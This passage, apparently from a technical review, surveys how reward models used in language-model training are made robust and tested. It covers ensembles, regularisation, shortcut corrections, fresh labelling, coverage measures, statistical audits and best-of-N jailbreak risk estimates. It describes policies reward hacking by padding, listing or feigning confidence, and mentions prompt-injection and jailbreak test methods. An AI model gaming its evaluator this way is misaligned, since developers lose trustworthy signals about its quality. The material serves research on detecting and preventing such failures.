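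The combined training had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, which averaged 62.9% over two benchmarks, against 63.3% without it. It did help the policies trained with the reward models. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B policies with reward models of the same size and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts. With the stronger of two KL penalties, the policy from the medium-strength robust reward model won 46.1% of comparisons and lost 39.9%. With the weaker penalty, it won 46.3% and lost 42.6%. The policies trained with robust reward models also tended to stay closer to the starting model. The gains are modest but statistically significant, and they come from a test in which policy training itself was the search against the reward model.

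### Training against an opponent that keeps learning

A fixed set of adversarial examples goes out of date as the policy and the reward model change. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proposes a continuing game in which a generator turns correct reasoning steps into subtly incorrect ones and the reward model is trained to identify them. The generator is rewarded when the reward model accepts an incorrect step, which pushes the generator toward subtler errors as the reward model improves. This method requires a reliable way to check whether a step is correct, which is often available in mathematics but usually not for judgments of tone or helpfulness.

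A policy and an evaluator that are trained together can adapt to each other without getting any closer to what people want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that this adaptation may preserve errors they share, which can lead to a new and less visible form of reward hacking. It concludes that such training needs human preference data from outside the loop or strong adversarial competition within it.

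## Ensembles, regularisation and fresh labels

Retraining on adversarial responses fixes errors that a search has already found. Other remedies aim to limit the damage from undiscovered errors. Developers can combine several reward models, constrain the training of a single one, change its training pairs, or keep collecting labels while the policy trains. Each remedy assumes something about how reward models behave on unfamiliar responses, and fails where that assumption is wrong.

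### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. If the members make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

mean = average of the members' scores

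worst case = lowest of the members' scores

uncertainty-penalised = average − λ × (variance of the members' scores)

Suppose four members score a response 3 and a fifth scores it −1, while all five score another response 1.5. The first response ranks higher under the mean (2.2 against 1.5), but the second ranks higher under the worst-case rule (−1 against 1.5) and under the penalised rule with λ at 0.5 (0.92 against 1.5). The two cautious rules give the better result if the fifth member's low score reflects a real flaw, and the worse result if that score is a mistake.

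Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They trained the five members of each ensemble on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule showed any over-optimisation, but averaging the members' rewards did when the labels were noisy.

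With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The variance between the members' scores helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised score. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that only some members rated highly.

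These rules began as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward as uncertain, with each member's score equally likely, and imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the low scores but pays β for each unit of KL divergence. The adversary's best result is

effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members)

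A very large β keeps the adversary from changing anything, so the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β).

The normal approximation can be very inaccurate. For the response with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, a β of 0.1 gives an exact effective reward of −0.84, but the approximation gives −10.6, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is even harder to estimate from a few scores than the variance, which has a typical error of about 71% with five members. Their paper gives a derivation but no experiments, and it doesn't fix the main weakness of the rules it explains, which is that every rule gives a bad response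 a score of 3 when all five members do.

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how often this happens with human preferences. They compared five-member ensembles pretrained separately with ensembles that shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n with a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble, and the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

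Policies still learned to exploit the better ensembles during reinforcement learning. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble with separate pretraining, the policy wrote lists in about half of its responses. Summaries doubled in length, although raters' chosen summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. In each case the ensemble members gave high scores to the same habit, so combining their scores did not remove it.

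Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between ensemble members indicates uncertainty reasonably well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but poorly for responses far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning tends to move the policy into that region. An independent judge, a language model that had not seen the preference data, also detected more reward hacking than a larger reward model trained on that data.

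Later work puts numbers on the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the average of J scores whose errors have equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the members' errors are independent, averaging four members cuts the variance to a quarter. But in one test, four evaluators reduced it only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

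They also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose every member overrates padded answers by 1 point. The scores are then exactly what they would be if padded answers really were 1 point better, so only outside evidence about quality can tell the two cases apart. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as the ensemble grows, the resulting policy converges to the one that is best under the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

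More elaborate ways of combining scores have not clearly helped. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the plain mean gave a correct answer on 12 problems, the best single evaluator on 9, and the worst-case, penalised and covariance-weighted rules on 13 each. No difference from the mean was statistically reliable. The mean beat the average single evaluator by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Only 3% of the answers, which came from a small language model, were correct, so the test could detect only large differences between rules.

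An ensemble therefore protects well against errors peculiar to one training run, but does little against a preference that all its members learned from the same pairs. It also multiplies the compute needed for scoring by the number of members.

### Constraining a single reward model

Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that discourages some kinds of solution. Two examples are Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty and a term that anchors the reward model's representations. Other methods limit the scores themselves.

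The final layer of a reward model multiplies the internal representation of a response, a vector h, by a weight vector w:

r = w · h = |w| × |h| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A response can therefore get an extreme score simply because its representation is unusually long. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, identify an excessive spread in these lengths as the main source of over-optimisation. The Bradley-Terry loss can contribute to the spread by encouraging ever wider gaps on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

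Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch towards a sum of zero. Eisenstein and colleagues had applied a similar constraint to each pair separately. If the batch penalty is the square of the sum, and the N pairs in a batch are independent, its expected value is

N × (variance of the pair totals) + N² × (average pair total)²

where a pair total is the sum of the two scores in a pair. The penalty thus discourages pairs in which both scores are very high or both very low, even if such pairs would cancel out on average. A pair with scores of 5 and −5 adds nothing to it, so the model can still separate good responses from bad.

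Reward models trained this way were more robust on unseen inputs in all four scenarios that Hong and colleagues tested. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with the method on high-quality data beat the leading models of that size by more than 5% on complex preference tasks. A policy trained with this reward model wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges chat responses.

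The method assumes that extreme scores on unfamiliar responses are mostly mistakes. It does not directly correct wrong rankings. If it only shrank all scores by the same factor, best-of-n would select the same responses, and reinforcement learning would behave as if the KL penalty were stronger. Any further benefit must come from changing the relative scores. A moderate preference for flattery, shared by thousands of training pairs, would not produce an unusually large score, so the method could leave it unchanged.

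### Adding ratings of separate qualities

Preference pairs often leave open how much of a score should come from accuracy and how much from length. Ratings of separate attributes can supply some of that information. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach two output layers to one network. The first produces an ordinary score and learns from pairs. The second predicts ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The loss is the sum of the two:

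loss = −log(predicted probability of the rater's choice) + (squared error of the attribute ratings)

The two parts can use different prompts and responses. After training, a developer can discard the second layer and use only the ordinary score, which performed about as well as an average of both. Training on the attribute ratings shapes the representations that the first layer uses, because the network has to represent correctness and verbosity separately to predict each one.

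To test the method on unfamiliar prompts, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork preference pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings, then optimised policies on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. They scored the results with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. With reward models of 2 billion parameters, the joint method's gold reward kept rising under both PPO and best-of-n with up to 405 samples. GRM, an earlier method that also trains the reward model to generate text, improved under PPO but declined under best-of-n. A method that separates out length alone improved under best-of-n but declined under PPO.

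Averaging a pair-trained model with a separately trained attribute model was no substitute for the joint method. Under best-of-n, the average did worse than the pair-trained model alone, because the attribute model was weak. With larger, 7-billion-parameter reward models, neither the ordinary model nor GRM clearly over-optimised on the new prompts, so there was no collapse for the joint method to prevent, though it still achieved a higher gold reward.

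The accuracy results on RewardBench are more uneven than the averages suggest. These are for 2-billion-parameter models trained on 40,000 pairs, with the three comparison rows taken from earlier work:

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 37.5% | 66.2% | 58.4% | 64.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 96.1% | 38.2% | 58.8% | 67.6% | 65.2% |
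| GRM (best version) | 94.7% | 40.8% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| Joint training | 96.1% | 44.1% | 81.1% | 62.7% | 71.0% |

Joint training leads mainly because of its results on safety. It trails GRM by 14 points on reasoning, and all four methods do worse than guessing on Chat Hard. The paper also reports that a joint model with 7 billion parameters slightly outscored a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same attribute ratings (89.0% to 88.8%).

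Zhang and colleagues prove that a high ordinary score guarantees a minimum for the average predicted attribute rating:

average attribute rating ≥ c × (ordinary score) − ε

The proof assumes bounded representations and a non-negative correlation between the two kinds of score. But with bounded representations, an inequality of this form holds for any two such output layers if ε is large enough, so the guarantee weakens as ε grows. The guarantee also concerns predicted ratings, and on a response unlike any in the training data, both output layers can be wrong together because they use the same representation.

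### Changing what the pairs teach

Another approach is to change the training pairs so that shortcuts no longer predict the label. Srivastava and colleagues have a language model rewrite answers to make one quality better or worse at a time, then keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. Their method raised accuracy on RewardBench by up to 13.2% for safety and 7.2% for reasoning. It also improved best-of-n selection, and the gains persisted as n grew on RewardBench, school mathematics and a safety benchmark. This is encouraging because rare errors matter more when n is large.

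The method assumes that quality depends only on attributes the language model can name, and that this dependence stays the same when the raters or the response-writing models change. Rewrites can also change two things at once. A clearer answer may be longer, so a pair meant to teach clarity may also teach length. The method's tied pairs, which attach two answers to an unrelated question, penalise a reward model that always scores longer text higher, but they do not rule out one that rewards length only in relevant answers.

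Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, leave the pairs alone and change how much each one counts. For every known shortcut, such as length or tone, they measure how similar the chosen and rejected responses are. A combined similarity K, between 0 and 1, then enters the loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between score and shortcuts)

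where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the score difference is 1.5 and λ₁ is 1. If the two responses differ greatly in length and tone, K is near 0 and the first term is about 0.20. If they are alike, K is near 1 and the term rises to about 0.47. Training thus puts more pressure on pairs that the shortcuts can't explain. The second term directly discourages scores that rise or fall with a shortcut across a batch.

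Ye and colleagues report that their method consistently improves accuracy on several out-of-distribution preference datasets and makes the resulting policies rely less on shortcuts. Unlike the rewriting method, it requires a developer to name each shortcut in advance and provide a way to measure it, which can be a simple count or a language model's judgment. The correlation penalty also applies even when the measured feature is a real reason to prefer an answer. If longer answers to some kinds of questions are better because they are more complete, the penalty still discourages the reward model from scoring them higher. Fein and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to correct for agreement with the user.

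### Whether removing one shortcut strengthens another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that corrections of this kind can redirect optimisation towards other shortcuts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting four times.

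| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

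Why should a penalty on length affect confidence at all? Consider a starting model whose responses are long half the time and confident half the time. The reward model gives one point for length and one for confidence, and β is 1. Removing the point for length has very different effects depending on how the two features go together:

| In the starting model | Confident responses when both features earn a point | Confident responses when only confidence does |
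|---|---|---|
| 80% of long responses hedge, 80% of short ones are confident | 61% | 73% |
| Length and confidence are unrelated | 73% | 73% |
| 80% of long responses are confident, 80% of short ones hedge | 83% | 73% |

In the first row, the reward for length had been keeping confidence down because long responses tended to hedge, so removing it increased the bias towards confidence. In the last row, the same correction reduces both biases. Substitution is therefore possible but doesn't always happen, and its direction depends on how features are correlated in the policy's own responses.

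The evidence from real models is similarly mixed. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts in which other readers had judged them at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, which suggests that a length penalty could encourage flattery. In the training experiment, however, the policy's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

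The fall in trivia accuracy also has more than one possible cause. Hedging takes words, and the earlier audit by Fein and colleagues found that this reward model heavily penalised hedged answers, so the length penalty and the reward model both pushed the policy to hedge less. But a policy that writes less also has less room to work out an answer. The same audit found that the reward model already penalised correct solutions for being long, at least in mathematics, so adding a length penalty may have been an overcorrection from the start.

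Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models. The first recalibrates scores to remove their correlation with response length. It cut the average correlation across a set of chat responses from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction. On mathematics problems, they favoured longer responses more than before. The correction lowered the chat win rate in two cases and raised it in two others. The second correction, which Fein, Lamparth and others had proposed in their earlier audit, improved the results for four of the five reward models.

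A correction can thus help overall even if it sometimes fails, and the harder problem is knowing whether it worked in a given case. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always show this, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. They construct cases in which the reward model, the correction and the test data are identical and only the starting policy differs, yet the outcomes range from success to a fall in true reward. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed reported enough about the trained policies to rule out substitution.

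### Collecting labels from the current policy

Instead of relying on one fixed set of labels, a developer can collect new ones during training. The developer trains the policy for a limited stretch, has raters compare its new responses, retrains the reward model on the enlarged dataset, and repeats. Each round brings the reward model's training data closer to what the policy now writes, so the reward model does not have to extrapolate far. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained on the policy's own responses ranked them better than one trained on responses from elsewhere.

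Optimisation also helps direct labelling towards the errors it exploits, by making them common enough for raters to see. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses is bad and the reward model overrates it. A thousand pairs drawn from the starting model would contain about two bad responses, compared with about 32 in a thousand pairs drawn from its best-of-16 selections.

This works only if the policy does not move too far between rounds. Suppose a flaw appears in 1 in 100,000 responses at first, each round raises the probability of any response at most fourfold, and raters then compare 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 responses. If the flaw spreads as fast as the limit allows, the chance of missing it falls quickly:

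| Round | Share of responses with the flaw | Expected number among those labelled | Chance that raters have seen none so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.016% | 0.32 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.064% | 1.28 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.256% | 5.12 | 0.1% |

By the fourth round, raters have almost certainly seen the flaw, while it still affects only about 1 response in 400. If the limit were a 256-fold increase in a single round, the flaw would reach the same share before anyone had checked the policy's responses. The calculation assumes that raters recognise the flaw when they see it and that a few labels are enough to correct the reward model. The second assumption may not hold for a network that can memorise exceptions.

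Developers rarely know how fast a particular flaw is spreading, so they need some other sign that a round has gone on too long. One sign is rising disagreement within an ensemble. Another is a growing gap between the scores of two reward models trained on separate preference data, where one trains the policy and the other evaluates it. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this gap grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. Neither sign reveals errors that the reward models share, so neither can replace the new labels.

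### The dispute over whether new labels suffice

Some AI safety researchers think this loop largely solves the problem. They point out that people use the policy, and that the reward model is a tool for stretching a limited supply of human judgment. On this view, no single reward model has to withstand unlimited optimisation, because its errors matter only if training reaches them before the next round of labels. A fragile reward model mainly costs more money, because it needs fresh labels more often. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix failures that users can see, and assistants trained this way have become more helpful as the underlying models have grown.

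Sceptics doubt that labelling can keep up with optimisation. They argue that much of today's training from human feedback needs relatively little optimisation because it draws out abilities the language model already acquired in pretraining. Teaching a model to do something better than any person can might take far more, and developers would be tempted to rely on an old reward model for longer. Others reply that a model good at predicting many people's writing may already have abilities beyond those of any one of them, in which case light optimisation could remain enough. The two sides disagree about how many labels a given improvement will require, and experiments on current models can't fully settle the question.

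Fresh labels are not sufficient when failures are hard to judge. Suppose raters prefer a persuasive but wrong answer to a correct one 60% of the time. With unlimited labels, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer about 0.41 higher. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the policy's odds of giving the wrong answer rather than the correct one by about 58. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the reward model more certain. The error can fairly be attributed to human judgment rather than a lack of robustness, since a perfectly robust reward model would reproduce it. Correcting it would require better-informed raters or outside checks.

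The sides also disagree about how much harm a rare failure does. If the flaw in the table above is a clumsy or padded answer, the delay before raters notice it is tolerable, and the next round can correct it. If the flaw is an action that does serious and irreversible harm, correcting it after the first occurrence is too late. A reward model that never scored such an action highly could block it before it took effect, but the model would have to be reliable on the worst inputs as well as the policy's usual ones. Adversarial retraining can help by finding some rare failures before the policy produces them, but only those its search reaches.

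Another worry is that a policy may keep bad habits it learned when the reward model was wrong. Later labels might remove such a habit, or they might teach the policy to show it only where raters are unlikely to notice. One proposal is to train a trial policy against the current reward model, have raters judge its responses, and update the reward model, then discard the trial policy and restart from the previous checkpoint. The developer continues training only when the raters' judgments agree with the reward model's scores on the trial policy's responses. The policy that is kept never trains on rewards that raters have found to be wrong, though it can still learn from errors they missed.

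There is little direct evidence on any of this. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training began, and they leave open whether ensembles would help as much when reward models are regularly retrained on new labels. The number of runs discarded under the rehearsal scheme would at least be a useful measure of how much extra training a reward model's errors make necessary.

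## How coverage of new and adversarial cases is assessed

Developers cannot test a reward model on every response it will have to score, so they need to measure how much their training pairs and tests leave out. Researchers use the word "coverage" for three different quantities: how well the training pairs represent what the policy will write, how many kinds of failure a test suite contains, and how much searching it takes to find a failure. A reward model can do well on one and badly on the others. For example, its training pairs may closely match the policy's usual responses even though nobody has tried a jailbreak, and a test suite may contain fifty kinds of attack but only a weak attempt at each.

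### How well the training pairs represent the policy's responses

The most direct measure of coverage is the density ratio, the probability that the policy writes a response divided by the probability that the source of the training responses writes it. The coverage coefficients in the regret bounds are averages of these ratios. A developer can calculate these ratios if a language model with known probabilities wrote the training responses, but many preference datasets mix responses from several models.

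An average over sampled responses can also miss rare responses that matter. Suppose a flaw appears in 1 in 1,000 of the policy's responses but only 1 in 10 million of the training responses. The flawed responses have a ratio of 10,000 and add 10 to the true coefficient, which would otherwise be about 1. A sample of 500 policy responses contains no flawed ones 61% of the time, and the estimate then suggests almost perfect coverage. Ratios can also be misleadingly high. If a policy makes each word of a 500-word response 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 145, even if the change doesn't affect quality.

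Embedding distance compares the reward model's internal representations of responses instead of their probabilities. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures the cosine distance from each response to the average representation of a sample of training responses. An average can hide gaps in the training data. If half of the training representations point in one direction and half at right angles to it, their average points halfway between. A response that points in the same direction as the average has a distance of 0, although it resembles none of the training data, while every training response has a distance of about 0.29. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples avoids this problem. But no distance based on the reward model's representations can detect a difference that the model never learned to represent.

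Such distances can still be useful. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with PPO and ignored any response whose representation was too far from a set of reference clusters. In one run, the policy's win rate was 62.5% with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they ignored the same number of responses at random. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a second network to predict the reward model's early-layer features on the starting model's responses, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of an unfamiliar response. This requires prompts but no labels. However, if the starting model often writes a certain kind of response, that kind will seem familiar even if raters never compared an example of it.

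Bukharin and colleagues measure ensemble disagreement as the standard deviation of several reward models' scores. Ensemble disagreement misses errors that the models share, and it can also be high on familiar responses if raters contradicted one another about them. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests the effects of conflicting labels and unfamiliar data separately, by reversing training labels in one test and using unfamiliar data in another. Its method gave lower uncertainty on familiar than on unfamiliar data, unlike two earlier methods.

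Distance from the training data and disagreement among reward models can give conflicting estimates of coverage. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, policies trained with a stronger penalty for leaving the starting model wrote responses closer to the training average, but the reward models in the ensemble disagreed more about them. Distance fell and disagreement rose with each increase in the penalty (rank correlations of −1.00 and +1.00). The paper suggests that the responses had become less varied and had concentrated where the ensemble disagreed. A developer who relied on distance would have chosen the opposite penalty setting from one who relied on disagreement.

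*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each score an interval that is guaranteed to contain the reward with at least a chosen probability. The proof assumes that new responses are statistically interchangeable with those used to calibrate the intervals, and training a policy breaks that assumption. All these measures can help a developer choose which of the policy's responses people should label, but the developer needs those labels to check whether the reward model scores the responses correctly.

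### Counting kinds of failure

The number of failure types in a test suite depends on how its builders classify failures. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks on language models into 507 types, 401 of which appeared in the papers it reviewed. It notes that dividing the attacks differently would have produced different coverage figures.

Even with fixed categories, a simple count can mislead. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests AI agents by hiding instructions in material they read, counts a technique as covered once it has worked at least once. Attackers with more successes tend to cover more techniques, so the paper compares attackers at equal numbers of successes. *ASPIRE* (2026), a similar system, measures how evenly failures are spread over K categories:

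evenness = −(sum of pₖ log pₖ) / log K

where pₖ is the share of failures in category k. If 100 failures are divided equally among four categories, the evenness is 1. If 97 are in one category and one is in each of the others, it is 0.12, although both sets cover all four categories.

A search for adversarial cases can also become narrower as it improves. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacks of a repeatedly trained attacker were 37% to 39% less varied by round 12, as measured by embeddings, while its success rate stayed above the starting level. Part of the drop in variety was due to changes in length.

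### Reward Auditor

Perturbation suites such as reWordBench apply each kind of change to many preference pairs. Some drop in performance can occur by chance, so Reward Auditor (Zang and colleagues, December 2025) uses a statistical hypothesis test for each kind of change. The null hypothesis is that the change does not affect the distribution of the reward model's confidence in the chosen response, and the alternative is that it shifts this distribution downwards.

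The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. With N pairs, the test statistic is

t = effect size × √N

If confidence falls by an average of 3 percentage points across 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the effect size is 0.2 and t is 2. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random rounds of sign-flipping and c is the number of rounds that produce a t at least as large as the observed t. If 9 of 999 rounds do, the p-value is 0.01. A reward model fails if the p-value is below the significance level and the effect size exceeds a margin the developer has set.

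This procedure does not require normally distributed losses, and in practice the losses often were not normal. Zang and colleagues compared its p-values with those of a standard rank-based test and found a correlation above 0.85 for all ten changes. For an ordinary t-test, the correlation was as low as −0.02.

Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of the changes has any effect. Zang and colleagues therefore adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. With L tests and a target share of α, the standard version finds the largest k for which at least k of the p-values are no higher than αk/L, and flags the results with those p-values. Zang and colleagues divide this cutoff by the estimated probability that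 a change has no effect, which can differ between changes to prompts and changes to responses. For example, if α is 0.05, L is 10 and k is 4, the standard cutoff is 0.02. If the estimated probability is one half, the cutoff rises to 0.04.

These are the results for 26 reward models on the chat pairs of RM-Bench:

| Change | Applied to | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
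| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Random username | Prompt | 12 |
| Random web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Longer version | Responses | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Responses | 9 |
| Synonyms | Responses | 20 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 |
| Translation, longer and with Markdown | Responses | 11 |

Fifteen models had significant losses from changes to both prompts and responses, seven from changes to responses only, and four from neither. The paper's text reports that 21 failed on both, but its table does not support this. Translation caused a significant loss in all 22 models that had any.

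A non-significant result does not prove robustness. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of the four models that passed, all ten estimated effects were losses, and four were between 0.17 and 0.20. Every effect above 0.2 in the audit was significant, so this model might well have failed a larger test. The test also ignores gains in confidence. Longer and Markdown versions made Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B considerably more confident (effect sizes of −0.38 and −0.49), which may also be a sign that it relies on style.

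Zang and colleagues found a strong link between these losses and policy quality (a rank correlation of −0.88), but not between the change in accuracy and policy quality (−0.26, not significant). That comparison favours their own measure, because they had used it to pick the reward models. The results also depend on the pairs, since the same models had more frequent and more severe losses on RewardBench's chat pairs than on RM-Bench's.

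### Leaving out whole families

Suppose a developer has 1,000 adversarial responses, 200 from each of five families: typing errors, translation, padding, inserted sentences and role-play. If the developer sets aside a random tenth for testing, the training data still contain about 180 examples of each family. A good result shows only that the reward model can handle more examples of families it has trained on. In leave-one-family-out testing, the developer trains on four families and tests on the fifth, once for each family. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that developers report the gap in attack success between known and left-out families.

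Evaluators can also hold out whole subjects or raters from training and test the reward model on them. OpenAI's reward models lost little accuracy on raters left out of training, while the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 transferred poorly to Anthropic Helpful. Testing on a random split of the training data would not have shown either result.

The families used for training and testing need to differ substantially, because training on French translations and testing on Spanish ones is not much harder than a random split. The audit by Zang and colleagues offers some guidance, because they also measured which changes tend to affect the same models. Plain translation and translation with reformatting clustered together in every subject, so a developer should leave both out of training at once. In mathematics and code, the ten changes formed only two clusters.

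They also checked whether a model's weakness to changes in prompts predicted its weakness to changes in responses. The rank correlation was 0.90 for refusing harmful requests, 0.70 for code, 0.47 for chat and 0.38 for mathematics, where it was not significant. Results on one kind of change can therefore predict results on the other well in some subjects and poorly in others.

### Probing separate preferences

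A test suite can also leave out whole qualities that people care about. Wang and colleagues built MRMBench to examine six of them: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a response's rating for one quality from the model's internal representation. They train each probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and test it on about 1,000. The easy version of MRMBench has two classes per quality, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

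No reward model ranked high on every quality. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average on both versions, but on the hard version it scored 87.3% for harmlessness and 51.5% for correctness. RM-Gemma-2B, a smaller model, scored 54.5% for harmlessness on the easy version. Five of the models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity on the easy version, but that high score may mean little, because their probes could have reached it by giving every response the more common label.

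Wang and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well policies perform. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of data, and optimised a policy against each with PPO. Probe accuracy correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8 for every quality tested. But the reward models differed mainly in size and amount of training data, so almost any measure that improves with more data would have correlated with win rate.

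A probe also tests only whether the representation contains information about a quality. The final layer may give that information little weight, or the wrong sign, when it computes the score. MRMBench can therefore show that a reward model fails to represent harm, but a good result does not show that the model gives harmful responses low scores.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 independent responses and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. This is called the rule of three because the upper limit is about 3/n for n samples.

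A failure rate of 0.3% is low for a single response, but a best-of-1,000 search at that rate has a 95% chance of drawing at least one failure, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. If the reward model scores that failure above everything else, the search will select it. To keep the chance of drawing a failure below 5%, the failure rate must be below about 0.005%, and showing this takes about 58,000 samples without a failure. The tester needs about 58 such samples for each draw in the search, or about 930 for best-of-16.

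The rule of three assumes independent samples. Test prompts often come from templates, and prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are worth only about 294 independent ones, so the limit rises to roughly 1%.

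The limit also applies only to the kind of input in the sample. Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts were less than a third as similar to the user queries as they were to each other. Kaur notes that the test prompts could still resemble real attacks, which the sample of ordinary use does not represent.

### Success at larger search budgets

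An attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three jailbreak methods on 159 harmful requests. With one attempt per request against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that trains a model to write adversarial suffixes worked better than random changes to letters. By 15 attempts the random changes worked better, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes.

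Feng and colleagues can predict such results from fewer attempts. They assume that each request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the distribution to the results of n attempts per request and extrapolate to a larger number N:

success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^a

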